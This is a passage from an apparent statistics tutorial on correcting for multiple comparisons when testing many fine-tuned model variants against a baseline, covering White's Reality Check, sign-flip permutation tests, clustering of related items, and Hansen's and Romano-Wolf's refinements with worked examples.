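Prompts are sometimes also related to each other. A benchmark's author may write ten versions of one harmful request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Those ten items carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so resampling them separately makes the gains look more precise than they are. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that, for clustered items, intervals based on single items rejected 38 to 46% of the time at a nominal 5% level, compared with 8.5 to 8.8% when whole classes of items were resampled. A developer with clustered prompts should therefore draw whole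 clusters in step 3, using the same clusters for every variant. Multiple responses sampled from one prompt should be kept together for the same reason.

### 3,654 ways to forecast the stock market

White illustrates the test with daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He takes 29 indicators of the kind traders compute from past prices, such as recent momentum and differences between moving averages. Each set of three indicators defines a forecasting model, which makes 3,654 models. The baseline model uses no indicators and always forecasts the average of past returns, in keeping with the theory that past prices can't predict excess returns. White compares the forecasts over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994, using 500 resamples and q = 0.5.

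| Measure | Best model | Baseline | p-value if tested alone | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the market | 54.7% correct | 50.8% correct | 0.0036 | 0.204 |
| Typical forecast error (root mean square) | 0.006373 | 0.006410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |

The best model for direction was right on 415 days, 30 more than the baseline. If that model had been the only one tested, the probability of such a result with useless indicators would have appeared to be less than one in 250. Accounting for the search for the best model raises that probability to about one in five. White writes of the uncorrected value that "Anyone relying on this would be seriously misled".

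The best model for squared error used a different set of indicators, and its improvement was much less impressive to begin with. White could have skipped the full test here, because the Reality Check p-value can only be larger than the p-value of the best model tested alone. If the p-value of that model alone is already too high to reject the null hypothesis, the Reality Check p-value will be too.

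The direction result also shows how much the shared resampling matters. A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0036 by 3,654 to get about 13, then cap it at 1. If the 3,654 models were independent, at least one would almost certainly do that well by luck. But models that share indicators make similar forecasts, so the Reality Check's p-value is 0.204, roughly what 63 independent tests would give.

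The best of many candidates can still pass the Reality Check. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the test to 7,846 trading rules and a century of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The best rule for 1897–1986 passed with a p-value below 0.002, while the best rule for 1987–1996 had a p-value of 0.004 when tested alone and 0.341 under the Reality Check.

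### Adding variant 41

Searches rarely end on schedule, and White arranged the calculation so that a researcher can add models one at a time. After k variants, the developer needs only the best result so far and, for each resample b, the largest centered result so far:

V_k = max(V_{k−1}, √n·f_k)

V*_{k,b} = max(V*_{k−1,b}, √n·(f*_{k,b} − f_k)), for b = 1, …, B.

With 1,000 resamples, that makes 1,001 numbers. The developer must also keep the baseline's results and either the list of items drawn in each resample or the random seed that generated it. To add variant 41, the developer scores it on the same 400 items, computes its gain on each of the 1,000 stored draws, and replaces any running maximum that the new gain exceeds. The developer no longer needs the item-by-item results of the first 40 variants. White saw this as a way for researchers in different places to continue one another's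 searches without disclosing their models. Two teams fine-tuning the same base model could do the same.

White plots how the p-value changed as he added each of his 3,654 models. It dropped whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, staying flat for long stretches when the new forecasts resembled old ones. The order of the models was arbitrary, so only the final value counts. If a developer's p-value falls to 3% after variant 12 but ends at 20% after variant 40, the result for all 40 variants is 20%.

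Leaving out the failures makes the p-value too low. A discarded variant with a poor score has no effect on V, but it could have had the largest centered gain in some resamples. Without it, some values of V* are too small, and fewer of them reach V. Sullivan and his coauthors likewise warn that the corrected p-value for their 7,846 trading rules would be biased toward zero if those rules were the survivors of a larger set.

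### A large sample and a list fixed in advance

White's guarantee is asymptotic, so the p-value becomes accurate as the number of items grows. The test also becomes more powerful. If some variant truly beats the baseline, V increases in proportion to √n while the distribution of V* stabilizes, so a large enough evaluation will detect the improvement. We can't tell from the theory whether 400 items are enough. White cites simulations he ran with Ryan Sullivan, in which the test was usually but not always conservative and worked better when the data had fewer extreme values.

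Pass/fail items can't produce extreme values, but a variant and the baseline may disagree on too few items, which is likely when both pass nearly everything. If they differ on only four of 400 items, about 2% of resamples will contain none of the four, and the rest will draw their disagreements from those same four. Resampling can't add information, so the developer needs more items or harder ones.

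The theory also assumes that the number of variants stays fixed as the number of items grows. White's example fits this assumption poorly, because it has almost five models for every day of data. He argues informally, without proving it, that a longer list needn't hide a real improvement if the collection of models is not too complex. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) later proved that a related method can estimate the distribution of such a maximum even when the compared quantities far outnumber the observations, whatever their correlations. This *multiplier bootstrap* multiplies each item's data by a random normal number instead of redrawing items. In principle, a developer can therefore test 1,000 variants on only 400 items.

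A more demanding assumption is that the test results had no influence on which variants exist. White begins his instructions by supposing that the researcher has already specified a method for generating the models. His example satisfies this assumption, since anyone with the list of 29 indicators could have written down all 3,654 models before seeing any returns from the test period. A plan to save eight checkpoints at each of five learning rates also satisfies it. A developer who reads the failures of the first ten variants and then chooses training data to fix them violates it. Different test items would have produced different failures and a different eleventh variant, but the bootstrap redraws only the items and keeps the variants fixed.

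## How is the permutation version carried out, and when is it exact?

The permutation version keeps all 400 items, rather than redrawing them as White's bootstrap does, and uses sign flips, as in the earlier test of variant 17 alone. To test all 40 variants together, the developer tosses one coin per item in each round, applies the same sign flips to every variant and records the best total.

Both parts of this procedure are old. Ronald Fisher introduced sign flipping in 1935, using Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. Hemerik (2026) notes in *Multiple Testing* that 15 pairs allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sign patterns, which made the calculation very slow in Fisher's time. In 1993 Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed recording the largest statistic across all hypotheses in each rearrangement. Hemerik calls their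 method, *maxT*, by far the most popular way to control the family-wise error rate by resampling.

### The steps

1. Make a table of gains with a row for each item and a column for each variant. On pass/fail items, every entry is +1, 0 or −1. Add up each column and write down the largest total, T.
2. For every item, toss a fair coin to draw a plus or a minus.
3. Wherever the coin gives a minus, reverse the gains of all the variants on that item.
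4. Add up the columns again and write down the largest total, T*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times. If b of the B values of T* are at least as large as T, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1).

In the running example, variant 17 has a net gain of 17 items, so T is 17. Dividing every total by 400 would turn the totals into average gains without changing the p-value. Ties count against the developer, so a T* of exactly 17 adds to b.

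Using one sign for the whole row preserves the correlation between variants, as drawing whole rows does in the bootstrap. Two variants that win and lose on the same items still win and lose together after any set of flips. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) uses common sign flips for the same reason when it tests many alternative versions of one statistical analysis together.

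### Six items and three variants

A family small enough to work through by hand has three variants and six items:

| Item | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The best variant is A, and T = 4. Six items allow 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, few enough to check them all. The pattern + + − − + −, for example, reverses items 3, 4 and 6. A's total becomes 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, B's becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and C's stays at 1. The largest total is 4, so this pattern counts as a chance result as large as the real one, even though it comes from B rather than A.

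A totals 4 only when items 1 to 4 all have a plus. Items 5 and 6 don't affect A, so their signs can be anything, which gives four patterns. If the developer had tested only A, the p-value would be 4/64 = 0.0625.

B totals 4 when items 1, 2 and 5 have a plus and item 6 has a minus. Items 3 and 4 can have either sign, so again there are four patterns. C has only three nonzero gains, so it cannot total more than 3. One pattern, + + + + + −, gives both A and B a total of 4, so some variant reaches 4 in 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 patterns. The p-value for the best of the three is 7/64, or about 0.109.

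The Bonferroni correction multiplies A's p-value by three, giving 0.1875, or 12/64. This would be correct if each variant had four patterns and no two variants shared one, but here C has none and the other two variants have one in common.

The same 64 patterns give a corrected p-value for every variant. B's total is 2, and the largest total is at least 2 in 32 of the patterns, so B's corrected p-value is 0.5. Westfall and Young's method also has a stepwise form. If A had passed the test, the developer could remove it and compare B's total with the larger of B's and C's totals in each pattern. That larger total is at least 2 in only 24 patterns, so B's corrected p-value would be 0.375.

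### Why add 1?

Four hundred items have about 10¹²⁰ sign patterns, so the developer has to sample them. The obvious p-value is b/B, where b is the number of the B sampled patterns that do at least as well as the real data. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this is too small.

The real data correspond to the sign pattern with a plus everywhere. If the null hypothesis makes every pattern equally likely, then T and the B sampled values are B + 1 draws from one distribution, and T is equally likely to have any rank among them (ignoring ties). The chance that T is the largest is therefore 1/(B + 1), but the formula b/B gives zero in that case. Using (b + 1)/(B + 1) instead fixes this by counting the real pattern along with the sampled ones. The six-item example did not need this correction because its 64 patterns already included the real one.

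If the p-value is computed as b/B and the threshold is 5%, Phipson and Smyth's formula gives an actual false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, for 20 draws. For 1,000 draws the rate is 5.1%, and the excess hardly matters for a single test. The error matters much more if the developer computes a separate p-value for every variant and then applies Bonferroni. With 100 draws per variant, each of 40 useless variants has about a 1% chance of a p-value of exactly zero. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by 40, which leaves a zero unchanged, so up to a third of such searches would produce a false success. Phipson and Smyth wrote about genetics, where 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect.

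Recent studies of language models follow this advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 random sign patterns and notes that no finite number of draws can justify a p-value of zero. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) checks every pattern when it has 20 tasks or fewer. For 36 tasks it draws 100,000 patterns and counts the observed one among them.

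The formula is slightly too cautious when random draws repeat a pattern, which is common only if there are few patterns to choose from. The coin tosses should also be independent. The guarantee doesn't hold if a developer instead reverses exactly 200 of the 400 items each time to keep the draws balanced. It requires the patterns to form a mathematical group, and these don't, because applying two such reversals in a row usually gives one that doesn't reverse exactly 200 items. Hemerik warns that without this structure the false-positive rate can be much too high or much too low.

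### What makes the test exact

The argument about ranks relied on every sign pattern being equally likely. More precisely, reversing any set of items must leave the joint distribution of all the gains unchanged (Zinovev, 2026, *Confidence regions for a mean from sign-flipped residuals*). When this condition holds, the test is exact for any number of items and any statistic computed from the gains, including a maximum, even if the distribution differs between items.

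The sign-flipped versions of a table form the same set whichever version you start from. Under Zinovev's condition, the real table is equally likely to be any member of that set, so its best total is among the top 5% of the set's best totals at most 5% of the time.

For one variant, the condition holds if the variant and the baseline are exchangeable. On pass/fail items, a weaker assumption is enough. Each gain is +1, 0 or −1, so if the true average gain is zero, +1 and −1 must be equally likely. The test is then exact whenever the two models have the same true pass rate and the items are independent.

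That shortcut doesn't work for graded scores. Suppose a variant scores 9 points higher than the baseline on one item in ten and 1 point lower on the rest. Its average gain is zero, but it never scores 9 points lower on any item. The same problem can arise when each gain is an average over several responses.

### Several variants and one baseline

Most families have more than one variant, and there the exactness claim usually fails. Take two variants and a baseline that each pass any item 80% of the time, independently of one another. Each variant beats the baseline on 16% of items and loses on 16%, so each one's gains are symmetric. The two together are not:

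| Result on an item | Probability | Reversed result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variants beat the baseline | 12.8% | Both lose to it | 3.2% |
| First beats it, second ties | 3.2% | First loses, second ties | 12.8% |
| Second beats it, first ties | 3.2% | Second loses, first ties | 12.8% |
| Both tie | 52% | Both tie | 52% |

Both variants win when the baseline fails and they both pass, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8. Both lose when the baseline passes and they both fail, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2. Wins tend to occur together because a single baseline failure lets both variants win, while losses usually occur one at a time because each requires a separate failure by a variant.

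With one variant, a sign flip is the same as swapping the two models' results, but with two variants it often doesn't correspond to any relabeling of the models. Suppose the baseline fails an item and both variants pass it. Reversing both gains would require the baseline to pass and both variants to fail, but relabeling the three models always leaves one fail and two passes.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a baseline and 100,000 variants each pass any item 20% of the time, independently, and the developer has only five items. The baseline fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. When that happens, about 32 of the variants can be expected to pass all five, so the best total is almost certainly 5. No variant has a negative gain on any item, so flipping the signs on one or more items leaves every total below 5. Only the pattern with no flips, one of 32 possible sign patterns, reaches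 5. The p-value is therefore 3.1%, and the developer announces an improvement. The test's false-positive rate is about 33% at a nominal 5%, even though the test would be exact for any single variant chosen in advance.

If the true pass rate is 80%, the error is in the opposite direction. The baseline fails all five items only 0.03% of the time, so the test almost never rejects. The distortion shrinks with fewer variants and more items.

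### Why it works in large samples

Suppose two variants have gains d₁ and d₂ on an item. Flipping the signs of both gains leaves d₁², d₂² and d₁d₂ unchanged, because it multiplies each product by (−1)² = 1. In the 80% example, the average of d₁² is 0.32 and the average of d₁d₂ is 0.16, before and after flipping. When the true gains are zero, these averages, called *second moments*, determine how much each total varies and how closely the totals vary together.

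With enough independent items, the totals of a fixed family are approximately jointly normal. A normal distribution centered on zero is determined by its variances and covariances, so the flipped and real totals have nearly the same distribution, and so do their maxima. The test is approximate for a family that shares a baseline, and the approximation improves as the developer adds items.

For a single quantity, *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that the false-positive rate approaches its nominal value as the sample grows, even when the data are very skewed. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) describes exactness under symmetry as compatible with large-sample accuracy without it. A developer can therefore use one procedure and get an exact test whenever the symmetry holds.

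Sign flips don't preserve the *third moments*, such as the average of d₁²d₂. In the 80% example, that average is 0.128 − 0.032 = 0.096, because joint wins outnumber joint losses, and flipping makes it zero. Deng and Zhang (2017), in *Beyond Gaussian Approximation*, show that for the maximum of many averages, resampling schemes that reproduce the third moments work when the number of items is large compared with the fifth power of the logarithm of the number of variants. Earlier results for normal multipliers, which match only the first two moments, needed the seventh power. For sign flips of truly symmetric data, the fourth power is enough, under some further conditions. These results describe how the required number of items grows with the number of variants, but they don't give a minimum. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, going from 40 variants to 400 is much less of a problem than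 the five-item example might suggest.

A developer concerned about third moments can replace the coin flips with random multipliers devised by the statistician Enno Mammen. After subtracting each variant's average gain, the developer multiplies each item's row by 1.618 with probability 27.6% and by −0.618 otherwise. These multipliers average zero, and their squares and cubes both average 1, so the method approximately preserves the gains' third moments. However, it loses the exact guarantee that plain flips give when the gains are symmetric.

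The developer can also keep a guarantee for small samples by applying Bonferroni to the variants' separate sign-flip p-values. Each p-value is exact if that variant's gains are symmetric, whatever the joint distribution. *ARM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar choice in a method for finding which of several time series changed at some point. Its main test shuffles the time order in the same way for every series and records the largest statistic. This test is exact if the joint distribution of the unchanged series stays constant over time. When that is doubtful, *ARM* uses Holm's method, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, which needs only each series' own distribution to stay constant. In the six-item example, Bonferroni raises the p-value from 0.109 to 0.1875. With 40 variants, the winner would need at least ten disagreements with the baseline, all in its favor, to have any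 chance of passing.

### Naming the variant that passed

So far the null hypothesis has been that no variant beats the baseline. A developer who rejects it will probably want to say which variant is better. That requires the false-positive rate to stay at 5% even when some other variants are truly better, which statisticians call *strong control*. *Weak control* guarantees that rate only when every null hypothesis is true.

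*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) gives a sufficient condition called *subset pivotality*, which requires that the joint distribution of the test statistics for any group of useless variants not depend on whether the other variants are useful. With sign flips, the useless variants' totals come only from their own columns. If those columns are jointly symmetric, a useful variant elsewhere in the table can only raise the largest flipped total, which makes the test stricter, so it can't cause a false claim about the useless ones.

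Some useless variants may be worse than the baseline, and their gains then aren't symmetric around zero. Zinovev proves that the one-sided test still controls the family-wise error rate if the gains are jointly symmetric around their true averages.

### Shuffling model labels within an item

The within-item shuffle that compared the variants with one another can also include the baseline. For each item, the developer shuffles all 41 pass/fail marks. The developer then recomputes every variant's gain over the marks now in the baseline's column and records the largest gain. Because the shuffle relabels the baseline's marks along with the variants', sharing one baseline across variants does not invalidate the test. In the example with five items and 100,000 variants, this shuffle would be exact.

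The permutation version is exact only if all the models are exchangeable, which is a much stronger assumption than equal pass rates. Checkpoints from the same run violate this assumption, and shuffling erases the differences in how closely models resemble one another.

Suppose all 40 variants are identical copies of one model that beats the baseline on 33 items and loses on 24, for a gain of nine items. This is a single comparison, and sign flips give it a p-value of about 14%. On each of those 57 items, the 40 variants share one result and the baseline has the other. The shuffle assigns the baseline's result to one of the 41 models at random, so each model receives between one and two of these results on average, and all the models end up with nearly equal scores. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produces a gain of nine items, so the developer would report very strong evidence of an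 improvement that chance could easily explain.

Shuffling within a group makes sense when the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, shuffles demographic labels within each matched set of six versions of the same profile. Its null hypothesis is that the label makes no difference, so the six scores should be exchangeable. Shuffling across all the profiles would break up the matched sets.

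The benchmark also excludes from the test any statistic that depends only on the highest and lowest scores in each set, because reordering the scores never changes those and the p-value would always be 1. The same problem would arise if a developer tested the share of items that at least one of the 41 models passes.

### Items that must be flipped together

Related items, such as rewordings of one harmful request, need to share the same sign, as do repeated responses to one prompt. The bootstrap likewise draws related items as a cluster.

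Suppose a developer samples five responses to every prompt, and the five always agree. The variant and the baseline differ on ten prompts, and the variant wins seven. Flipping whole prompts gives a p-value of 17%. Flipping the 50 pairs of responses separately treats the result as 35 wins and 15 losses and gives a p-value of 0.3%. The second calculation counts each prompt five times, even though the extra responses added no information.

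*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests the memory of software agents across sessions, runs each of its 60 test cases with three random seeds and flips the three results for a case together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, flips whole families of related tasks together. It has only 14 families, so it could check all 16,384 patterns of flips. Gemini-3.6-Flash differed significantly from Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite (p = 0.0015) but not from Claude-Sonnet-5 (p = 0.59).

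The number of groups limits how small the p-value can get. Four groups have 16 sign patterns, so a variant that wins in all four can't get a p-value below 1/16, or 6.25%. A developer needs at least five groups to get a p-value below 5%, however many items each group contains.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, combines grouped flips with a maximum. The study looks at how Mistral-7B, a small open language model, uses demographic information when predicting survey answers. Robbani replaced part of the model's internal activity while it processed one group's identity with activity from another group, and measured whether the prediction moved toward the second group's real answers. Repeating this at each of the model's 32 layers gave 32 candidates for the best layer. Each experiment had 240 items, but they came from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. The p-values for the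 best layer depend heavily on what is flipped:

| Demographic attributes | p-value, flipping 240 items | p-value, flipping 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and political ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four of the six results look significant when the items are flipped separately, but none does when paired items are flipped together. Robbani treats the paired version as the real test.

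The first row also shows how much searching across layers raises the p-value. Its best layer was layer 11, which Robbani had already singled out earlier in the study. That layer has a p-value of 0.002 when tested alone, with whole pairs flipped, but 0.066 when tested as the best of 32 layers with the same data and test statistic.

### Sign flips or White's bootstrap?

The permutation and bootstrap versions give similar answers for most variants. Variant 17's flipped totals have a standard deviation of √57, or about 7.5 items, and its bootstrap totals have almost the same spread. Neither version is exact when several variants share a baseline, and the bootstrap isn't exact even for a single variant.

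The two methods differ more for variants far from the baseline, because White's method subtracts each variant's observed gain and plain sign flips don't. Suppose one checkpoint is broken and fails every item, so its gain is −1 on the 320 items that the baseline passes. Sign flips turn about half of these losses into wins, which gives its total a standard deviation of √320, or about 18 items. The total reaches 17 in about 17% of draws, so the p-value for variant 17 can't be much lower than that, however the other checkpoints behave. In White's bootstrap, the same checkpoint reaches 17 in only about 2% of resamples.

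Dividing each total by the square root of the variant's number of disagreements removes most of this effect. Variant 17 then scores 17/√57 = 2.25, which the broken checkpoint exceeds in about 1% of draws. Flipping signs doesn't change how many items a variant and the baseline disagree on, so the division doesn't affect exactness. For graded scores, the developer would divide by the square root of the sum of squared gains. Zinovev points out that flips don't change this either.

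The developer could instead subtract each variant's average gain before flipping signs, as White does before taking the maximum. The test is then no longer exact, even for one variant with symmetric gains. Zinovev computed the false-positive rate of a two-sided test of this kind on normally distributed data. At a nominal 5% level, the rate was 10.4% with 10 observations, 8.1% with 16 and 6.6% with 30.

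With several hundred unrelated items, either the bootstrap or scaled sign flips should work. With only about a dozen independent groups of items, separate sign-flip tests with a Bonferroni correction are safer, because their guarantee doesn't depend on a large sample.

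## How do similar variants and poor variants change the result?

Variants fine-tuned from one model tend to fail on the same items, so testing 40 of them gives fewer than 40 independent chances of a good score by luck. A test that treats them as independent sets the required gain too high. Including poor variants can also raise the required gain, even when nobody would have considered releasing them.

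### How much luck similar variants share

Suppose again that all 40 variants have a true pass rate of 80% and a standard error of 2 points, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0 the scores vary independently, and at ρ = 1 they rise and fall together. For ρ between 0 and 1, variant k's score can be written as

score_k = 80 + 2(√ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·E_k),

where Z and all the E_k are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z is the luck that the whole family shares, such as a sample of items that happens to be easy. E_k is variant k's own luck. The squared weights add up to 1, so each score keeps its standard error of 2 points. Two scores have only Z in common, which gives them a correlation of ρ.

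Z moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which variant wins, and it averages zero. Only the E_k lift the expected best score, which is therefore

80 + 2 × 2.16 × √(1 − ρ).

With independent variants, luck raises the best score by 4.3 points on average. When the variants' scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the increase is only about 1.4 points, because it scales with √(1 − ρ), which is 0.32.

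The score needed to pass the test falls less steeply. Z averages zero over many samples of items, but in any one evaluation it may raise all 40 scores together, and the test has to allow for that. The table gives approximate one-sided 5% cut-offs, treating the baseline's pass rate as known:

| Correlation ρ | Items on which two variants disagree | Expected best score | 5% cut-off, in standard errors | Score needed | Chance that the best reaches 84.25% |
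|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 of 400 | 84.3% | 3.0 | 86.0% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 83.1% | 2.8 | 85.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 13 | 81.4% | 2.3 | 84.5% | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 1.64 | 83.3% | 2% |

The last row describes 40 identical copies, which are equivalent to one variant. At ρ = 0.9 the cut-off is about as strict as for four independent variants, but at ρ = 0.5 it is as strict as for 22. Near-duplicates therefore raise the cut-off only a little, while moderately similar variants raise it almost as much as unrelated ones. Variant 17's score of 84.25% is below the cut-off in every row except the last.

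The second column lets a developer estimate ρ from the results. Two variants that each pass 80% of items disagree on a fraction 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − ρ) of them, so 13 disagreements in 400 items correspond to a correlation of about 0.9. Using a single ρ is a simplification, because checkpoints from one run will usually resemble each other more than checkpoints from different runs. The bootstrap and the sign flips don't need an estimate of ρ, so the formula is mainly useful for planning, before there are results to resample.

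### The baseline's share of the correlation

Comparing every variant with the same baseline makes the gains correlated, even if the variants have nothing in common, because random error in the baseline's score affects every gain.

Suppose all the scores, including the baseline's, are independent and have variance σ². A gain is a variant's score minus the baseline's, so its variance is 2σ². Two gains share only the baseline's score, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is one half.

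The correlation between two gains is still one half if the models are all equally alike. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, including pairs with the baseline, the variance of a gain shrinks to 2σ²(1 − ρ) and the covariance of two gains to σ²(1 − ρ). Both shrink by the same factor, so each gain is more precise but the correlation between gains doesn't change.

The gains become more strongly correlated when the variants resemble one another more than they resemble the baseline. That is probably common after fine-tuning, because the variants have all moved away from the original model in similar directions. If two variants' scores have correlation r, and each has correlation s with the baseline's score, the gains have correlation

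(1 + r − 2s) / (2(1 − s)).

Variant 17 and the baseline disagree on 57 items, so s is about 0.55. If r is 0.9, the gains have a correlation of about 0.89.

### What Bonferroni and Holm give up

The Bonferroni correction works for any family of variants because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the 40 separate chances, and 40 × 0.125% is 5%. The sum equals the true chance only if two false alarms never happen together. With similar variants they often do, because the same lucky items raise several scores at once, and the sum then counts the same luck several times.

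In the setting of the table above, Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate is about 3% at ρ = 0.5 and below 1% at ρ = 0.9. This extra caution makes the developer miss more real improvements. A variant with a true pass rate of 85% clears Bonferroni's threshold of about 86% roughly 30% of the time, but it would clear the 84.5% threshold that is sufficient at ρ = 0.9 about 60% of the time.

In Holm's stepwise version, the developer sorts the 40 p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/40, the next with 5%/39, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The smallest p-value has to meet the same standard as before, so Holm's version never helps to show that at least one variant beats the baseline. It can only identify more variants once the best one has passed. Romano and Wolf point out that if all the p-values were identical, a developer could safely compare each one with 5%.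 Neither method accounts for this kind of similarity.

Romano and Wolf's simulations illustrate how much similarity can matter when a method accounts for it. They compared 40 investment strategies with a benchmark, using 100 observations and a 10% error rate. Six of the strategies were truly better than the benchmark. Their bootstrap method identified an average of 2.3 of the six when all the returns were independent, and 3.9 when every pair of returns, including pairs with the benchmark, had a correlation of 0.5.

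Most of that improvement seems to come from the strategies' resemblance to the benchmark, which makes each difference more precise. In another simulation, the strategies were unrelated to the benchmark but formed two groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and a slightly negative correlation between the groups. The method then found 2.6 of the six, barely more than with independent returns. A developer may gain more by choosing a baseline that fails on the same items as the variants than by accounting for how the variants resemble one another.

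### How poor variants hide a good one

Poor variants make White's Reality Check stricter than its nominal 5% level, because the test treats every variant as exactly as good as the baseline. Romano and Wolf illustrate the general effect with a single normally distributed measurement. A one-sided 5% test has a false-positive rate of only 1.6% if the true mean is half a standard error below zero.

Poor variants do the most damage when they are also noisy. Suppose the best of 40 ordinary variants gains 6 points. Each gain has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the correlation between gains is 0.89, as calculated above. The 5% cut-off is then about 4.4 points, so the best variant passes with a p-value below 1%.

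Suppose the developer also scored 20 checkpoints from runs in which the learning rate was far too high. Each passes half the items, roughly at random, and scores about 30 points below the baseline, so nobody would release it. But each disagrees with the baseline on half the items, so its gain has a standard error of √((0.5 − 0.3²)/400), or 3.2 points.

The Reality Check centers each checkpoint's resampled gains by subtracting its observed gain of −30 points, which leaves only the noise. The largest of the 20 centered gains averages about 4.7 points and exceeds 6 points in roughly 29% of resamples. The p-value of the best ordinary variant therefore rises from below 1% to about 29%, even though that variant is unchanged.

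### Hansen's two changes

Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, addresses both the noise and the poor performance. Let s_k be the standard error of variant k's gain. Hansen divides each gain by its standard error, so the max statistic is

T = max(0, f_1/s_1, …, f_m/s_m),

where f_k is variant k's observed gain and m is the number of variants. In each resample, the developer computes

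T* = max(0, (f*_1 − c_1)/s_1, …, (f*_m − c_m)/s_m),

and the p-value is the share of resamples in which T* is at least as large as T. White would subtract c_k = f_k for every variant. Hansen does so only if the variant isn't too far below the baseline:

c_k = f_k if f_k/s_k ≥ −√(2 ln ln n), and c_k = 0 otherwise.

With 400 items, √(2 ln ln n) is about 1.89, so an ordinary variant with a standard error of 1.9 points falls below the threshold when it scores more than 3.6 points below the baseline. The developer then subtracts nothing from that variant's resampled gains, so they stay near its observed negative gain. The 20 bad checkpoints are more than 9 standard errors below the baseline, so they practically never produce the maximum.

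Each of Hansen's two changes makes a visible difference in this example:

| Test | Gain an ordinary variant needs |
|---|---|
| White's Reality Check, 40 ordinary variants only | 4.4 points |
| White's Reality Check, with the 20 bad checkpoints | 8.6 points |
| The same 60 variants, dividing by standard errors | 5.3 points |
| Hansen's test, same 60 variants | 4.4 points |

In Hansen's simulations, the new test was more powerful than the Reality Check and less sensitive to poor alternatives. Hansen also applied the test to a large set of regression forecasts of American inflation, where it rejected the hypothesis that none of them beat a random-walk forecast.

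The line at √(2 ln ln n) is a compromise. With 400 items, a variant that is truly as good as the baseline will fall below the line about 3% of the time, and the test then underestimates how well that variant could have scored by luck. This chance shrinks very slowly as the number of items grows. Hansen therefore suggests reporting two more p-values as bounds. The upper bound subtracts every variant's observed gain, as White does. The lower bound assumes every variant that scored below the baseline is truly as poor as its score. If the bounds are far apart, the conclusion depends on how the developer treats the poor variants.

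Under Hansen's rule, a developer can't drop failed variants before running the test. A variant only 2 points below the baseline still counts in full.

### Naming every variant that beats the baseline

A developer who finds that the best variant passes may want to know which others also pass, since a slightly less safe variant might be cheaper to run or more helpful. The developer can find them with Romano and Wolf's method, which repeats the bootstrap test on a shrinking set of variants.

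In the version that divides gains by standard errors, the developer finds the largest centered gain over all the variants in each resample, then takes the 95th percentile of these values across the resamples as the cut-off. Every variant whose gain is above the cut-off passes. The developer then removes those variants, recomputes the cut-off for the remaining ones from the same resamples, and checks them again. The procedure stops when no more variants pass.

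Suppose variants A, B and C have gains of 3.50, 1.95 and 0.75 standard errors. The gains have a correlation of one half, as they would with a shared baseline and three equally similar variants. In a large sample, the cut-offs would be approximately these:

| Round | Variants compared | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2.06 | A passes |
| 2 | B, C | 1.92 | B passes |
| 3 | C | 1.64 | C fails, and the procedure stops |

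The one-step test would have found only A significant. Holm's method would also have stopped there, because B's p-value is 2.56% and Holm's cut-off at that step is 2.5%. A difference this narrow is typical with three variants, but the gap between the cut-offs would be much wider with 40 closely related ones.

Lowering the cut-off after A passes doesn't increase the family-wise error rate. If A is truly better than the baseline, it can't be a false positive, so the developer needs protection only against lucky results from B and C. If A is not truly better, the developer has already made a false claim in round 1, and further false claims don't matter because the family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one. More generally, all the useless variants are still in the comparison when the first false claim occurs, so the cut-off is at least as high as the one needed to protect against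 all of them. The chance of a first false claim therefore stays near 5%.

This argument shows that the procedure has strong control in large samples, and Romano and Wolf prove it without the subset pivotality condition that Westfall and Young relied on. The extra rounds don't make it easier to show that at least one variant beats the baseline, since that depends entirely on round 1.

The extra rounds help most when many variants are truly better. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with correlations of 0.5 and gains divided by standard errors, testing in multiple rounds found 3.9 of the six better strategies, compared with 3.8 for a single round. When all 40 strategies were better, it found 29.3 instead of 25.2.

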